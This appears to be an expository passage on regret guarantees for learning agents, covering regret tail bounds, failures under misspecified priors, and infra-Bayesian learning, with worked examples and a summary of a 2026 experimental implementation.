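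We can apply this to a bird that chooses between a good lever and one that releases seeds with probability 0.5. Over a million steps, the bird tries a lever that has never released seeds about 20 times before giving up on it, because a lever with probability 0.5 would fail that many times in a row only once in a million cases. If the good lever releases seeds with probability 0.9, it fails 20 times in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰. If it releases them with probability 0.6, that probability is about 10⁻⁸. The bird is most likely to give up on the good lever when the two levers are nearly equal, but then each wrong choice also loses fewer seeds on average.

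Fan and Glynn prove that doubling the amount of exploration lowers the probability of losing more than x from about 1/x to about 1/x². The probability that a run of a million steps is nearly useless then falls to about 10⁻¹², while average regret roughly doubles.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows how much a designer can reduce the probability of large regret by accepting a higher average regret. If the designer knows the number of steps T in advance and accepts an average regret of order √T, the probability of a much larger regret can fall to about e^(−√T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, the average regret is about 1,000 and the probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the designer doesn't know T, the probability of regret above x falls only as e^(−√x), which is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ for x = 10,000.

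*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) extends this work to MDPs that restart after every episode. Its optimistic agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. In standard algorithms this bonus depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes K, but here it depends on a power Kᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. A larger a makes very large regret less probable but raises the bound on average regret. That bound also depends on the smallest loss in value from any suboptimal action, because mistakes that lose very little are the hardest to detect.

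In the environments these results cover, large regret builds up from many small losses. Panda and Agrawal mention clinical trials, where a bad run would give many patients an inferior treatment. Someone monitoring such a trial has time to intervene before most of the harm occurs. When a single action can ruin the agent, there may be no warning, and more exploration can make ruin more probable. For example, the posterior sampler facing the untestable button presses it sooner if it redraws more often.

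## When the true environment is not in the prior

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that the learning problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the prior. If it is not, a bound on Bayesian regret does not limit the agent's regret in the true environment.

An agent that acts in the physical world can't expect its prior to include the true environment. An exact description of the world would be far too large for the agent to store or compute with. The world also contains the agent, and an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. Other agents raise the same problem. Gelb (2025) notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that if one agent has a perfect model of a second, the second can't have a perfect model of the first, because it would then have a perfect model of itself.

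A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the largest group with no links between them. Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but for a network of n points that are all linked, they are n and 1, so the agent can identify the function from its output on that one network. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. A class of hypotheses that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

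A wrong prior is sometimes harmless. In Gelb's example, an agent predicts coin tosses, assuming that they are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally probable. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability of heads approaches 1/2, which is the best approximation in its class. But if the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each long run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, which won't appear in the next run. If it bets on the side it considers more probable, it is wrong for about the first third of every run.

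### A policy that fails on one pattern

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi shows that a policy can have almost no regret in every environment of a class and still fail completely outside it. In the example, action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0. After each action, the agent also observes a 0 or a 1 that doesn't affect the reward. The prior covers only bandits, so under every hypothesis the probability of each observation depends only on the current action. The policy takes Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. After the first deviation, it takes X forever.

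In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If both observations are equally probable after Y, the pattern survives k steps with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the regret is

(1−γ) · (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1−γ)/(1−γ/2).

This is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0002 at γ = 0.9999. The regret is at most 2.2(1−γ) on every bandit, so Bayesian regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 for every prior over bandits. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent takes Y at every step and has a regret of 1 at every γ.

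The agent can still fail when the pattern is slightly noisy. Matolcsi describes a similar policy that takes Y as long as the numbers of 0s and 1s stay close and the same observation rarely comes twice in a row. Enlarging the class doesn't solve the problem either. The class of all communicating POMDPs with finitely many states includes one that produces the alternating pattern, so a policy that learns this class must do well on that pattern. But the policy can still fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. A long stretch of this sequence is extremely improbable under every hypothesis in the class, but the sequence follows a simple rule that the real world might also follow.

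Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, since there is no clear reason why an agent would have this flaw. A Bayes-optimal agent would not have it, because taking X instead of Y would be better under every hypothesis.

### False promises

Bayes-optimal agents can fail in a different way. In Matolcsi's second example, the observations spell out promises in Morse code. Suppose, for illustration, that action X gives a reward of 0.5, action Y gives none, and a light adds 0.5 at every step when it is on. In the true environment the light never comes on, so the best policy always takes X and has a value of 0.5.

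The first message promises that if the agent takes Y until step 1,000, the light will stay on for the next million steps. At step 1,000 nothing happens. A new message apologises for the lie and makes a similar offer for step 2,000, the next makes one for step 4,000, and so on. Each offer for step n promises n² steps of light.

Under the k-th hypothesis in the agent's prior, the first k−1 promises are false, the k-th is true, and the messages then stop. This hypothesis has weight proportional to 1/2ᵏ. The agent can ignore all other hypotheses because they make such messages so improbable. It therefore gives the current promise a probability of 1/2 of being true, however many earlier promises have failed.

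To obey a new promise for step n, the agent must give up the reward from X between steps n/2 and n. With a long horizon, this is worthwhile if γ^(n/2) is above 2/3, so the agent obeys until n exceeds about 0.81 effective horizons. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, it takes Y for the first 512,000 steps and has a regret of 0.20. As γ approaches one, its regret stays between about 0.17 and 0.28, because a more patient agent also acts on more distant false promises.

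Each promise covers only a fixed number of steps, so none of the hypotheses contains a trap. The promise hypotheses therefore form a learnable class, and the Bayes-optimal family learns it. The family fails only in the true environment, where every promise is false.

This failure depends on an odd prior, since a prior that favours simple hypotheses might give as much weight to the possibility that the light rewards those who disobey. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved a related result in 2011 for a predictor with a universal prior. If every second bit of a sequence is the same, the predictor's probability for those bits approaches 1, even if no program can generate the other bits. Matolcsi leaves open whether anything similar holds for agents that expect their actions to bring large rewards later.

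### Bounds that grow with the distance from the truth

One response is to accept a loss that depends on how far the truth is from the agent's hypotheses. Suppose that, after every history and action, the true probability of any event at the next step is within δ of its probability under some hypothesis. We can then simulate the two environments side by side so that they diverge with probability at most δ at each step. The value of any policy differs between them by at most δ/(1−γ). Applying this to both the agent's policy and the best policy gives

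regret in the true environment ≤ regret under the hypothesis + 2δ/(1−γ).

At a horizon of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, the extra term is 0.02. But for a fixed δ the term grows with the horizon, so the bound is uninformative in the limit as γ approaches one. It is also uninformative for the alternating pattern, since δ is at least 0.5 for every bandit.

According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), most existing bounds of this type apply only to algorithms that learn without a model of the environment. The bounds also typically require a close approximation in every state, but realistic approximations often fail outside a particular region. A second approach lets the environment change adversarially between episodes, but this often makes learning intractable.

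### Hypotheses judged by their worst member

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Kosoy explained in a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP that its purpose is to analyse learning when the agent's hypotheses can't include the true environment. A hypothesis, called a law, is now a set E of environments, and a policy's value under the law is its value in the worst of them:

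V(π, E, γ) = min V(π, μ, γ) over all μ in E.

Regret compares this with the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve:

Reg(π, E, γ) = max V(π′, E, γ) − V(π, E, γ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Bayesian regret is again the average over a prior w, which now assigns weights to laws:

BR(π, w, γ) = Σ w(E) · Reg(π, E, γ).

A class of laws is learnable if there is one family of policies whose regret goes to zero under every law in the class as γ approaches one. If each law contains only one environment, these definitions reduce to the ordinary ones.

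The true environment no longer has to be a hypothesis itself, as long as it belongs to one of the laws. The agent's value is then at least the best worst-case value for that law minus the agent's regret. If several laws contain the true environment, this bound holds for each of them, so an agent with low regret gets nearly the highest value that any of them guarantees. Kosoy suggests that one way to build such a prior is to start with hypotheses too complex to use and replace each with a simpler law that contains it.

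The theorem on Bayes-optimal families also holds for laws. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* shows that for any non-dogmatic prior over a learnable countable class of laws, the policies with the highest prior-averaged worst-case value learn the class. The argument is much the same, because regret under a law still lies between 0 and 1.

Learnable classes include bandits in which an adversary picks each lever's reward probability at every step, within limits set by the law. The agent can favour the lever with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. If a lever guarantees 0.4 per step, its average can't stay below 0.4 for long, and the agent stops favouring any other lever whose average falls below that. Kosoy also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other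 whatever the adversary does.

Gelb uses a bet to show how worst-case evaluation can protect an agent from a better-informed one. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability that the answer is "yes". Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which question to ask Bob. Bob wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers don't affect the truth, so he values each bet at 5 cents. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a law that allows Omega to choose the question in any way. Every bet then has a negative worst-case value, so the agent declines.

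### What low regret now rules out

The policy that failed on the alternating pattern no longer passes if the class includes the law that allows any observations. Under this law, always taking X still guarantees a reward of 1 per step. The flawed policy's worst case is the alternating pattern, where it gets no reward, so its regret is 1.

The flaw can return if the observations also affect the reward. Suppose X adds 0.2 to the reward, a 0 adds 0.8, and Y and a 1 add nothing. An unconstrained adversary can hold the agent to 0.2 per step by always showing a 1. To exploit the flaw, it would have to show a 0 every second step, which would give the agent an average of 0.4. Exploiting the flaw therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case value, so the policy has almost no regret. But if the real environment alternates between 0 and 1, the agent averages 0.4 per step when it could get 0.6.

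*A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, also by Matolcsi, shows how an agent can benefit from a partial description of the square-free sequence. The agent guesses each bit and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. An ordinary learner that considers only finite-state machines could get every bit wrong. An infra-Bayesian learner can include in its prior the law that every fourth bit is 0 and that an adversary who knows the agent's guesses controls the rest. Under this law, a policy that guesses 0 at every fourth position is right at least a quarter of the time, so any policy with low regret must do almost as well. Adding the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 raises the guarantee to a third.

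The agent still doesn't have to learn the rule about fourth bits. It could guess 1 every time and be right about 61% of the time, because that is the share of numbers that are square-free. Matolcsi would have liked a proof that the agent gets the fourth bits right. Kosoy considers overall success more important, because a wrong guess at one bit could make others easier to guess.

### Regret bounds for partial descriptions

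Appel and Kosoy go beyond learnability and bound how fast regret falls. In their setting, each law assigns a convex set of possible observation probabilities to every action, and an adversary may choose from this set differently in each of T rounds. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best guaranteed reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the observations that would follow each action.
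2. It looks for laws whose sets contain these predictions or come close to them.
3. It randomises over actions so as to limit the largest regret under these laws.

The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret remains in step 3 if the predictions may miss a law's set by about ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the total prediction errors grow more slowly than T, regret grows at most as fast as Tᵖ for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a bound.

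The predictions in step 1 come from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each law. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true law, that law's bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. Another bettor profits when the market predicts too much reward. This bettor is needed because a law may guarantee only that a lever pays at least 0.7, and a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with that law even if the lever always pays 0.8.

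For one family of bandits, the new regret bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class, while the bound in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grows quadratically. For episodic MDPs with H steps per episode, where an adversary chooses among possible transitions, the new bound is Õ(H√(S³AT)), where T is the number of episodes and the total reward per episode is at most about 1. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, with S = 20 states and A = 4 actions, the new bound is better only after about 5 billion episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

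### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only problems without states, such as bandits. When each hypothesis contained a single environment, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four bandit problems.

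In a second test, the reward probability could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second lever, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

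Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave $1 in an open box. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it correctly left the $1 whenever the accuracy was above 55%.

The most informative test used two levers, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. The table converts the reported regret into wrong pulls, which are pulls of the 0.7 lever in risky worlds and of the 0.3 lever in safe ones.

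| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median wrong pulls out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 1 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 1 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 63.5 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 99 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 1 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the harm from a badly wrong prior, but in safe worlds it almost never used the better lever. The wrong prior still gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the test covers environments that the prior underweights, not ones it excludes. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

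### How much the guarantees leave open

In 2023 Matolcsi called the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones, and doubted that much stronger ones would follow. An agent with a suitable prior can still fall for the Morse code promises. It can also stop acting on a rule it has learned. Suppose a law guarantees a reward of 0.5 per step to an agent that keeps its hand off a hot stove, and touching the stove lowers the reward by 0.2. If unexplained good luck adds 0.2 per step, the agent can touch the stove every time and still get the guaranteed 0.5, so a regret bound doesn't rule this out. The newer bounds by Appel and Kosoy also measure regret against a guaranteed value, so the same objection applies to them.

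Kosoy answered that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. A natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. Matolcsi replied that the agent in the example has already burnt its hand many times, and that it should still be guaranteed to stop touching the stove even if the weather is good.

One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average. Matolcsi doubts that this works. If the law averages over a fixed period, the real environment may violate it with ever longer stretches of bad luck. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on γ, which can make a class unlearnable. For example, under one such law, the stove would burn the agent for one effective horizon and then turn things to gold. The agent would need a large share of its life to test this,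 however close γ is to one.

Infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve the problem of traps. A single environment is also a law, so the two button environments remain unlearnable as a pair. If we put both environments into one law, an agent that chooses a button by tossing a fair coin achieves the best possible worst-case value, 0.5. It therefore has zero regret under the law, even though its chance of ruin is still one half.
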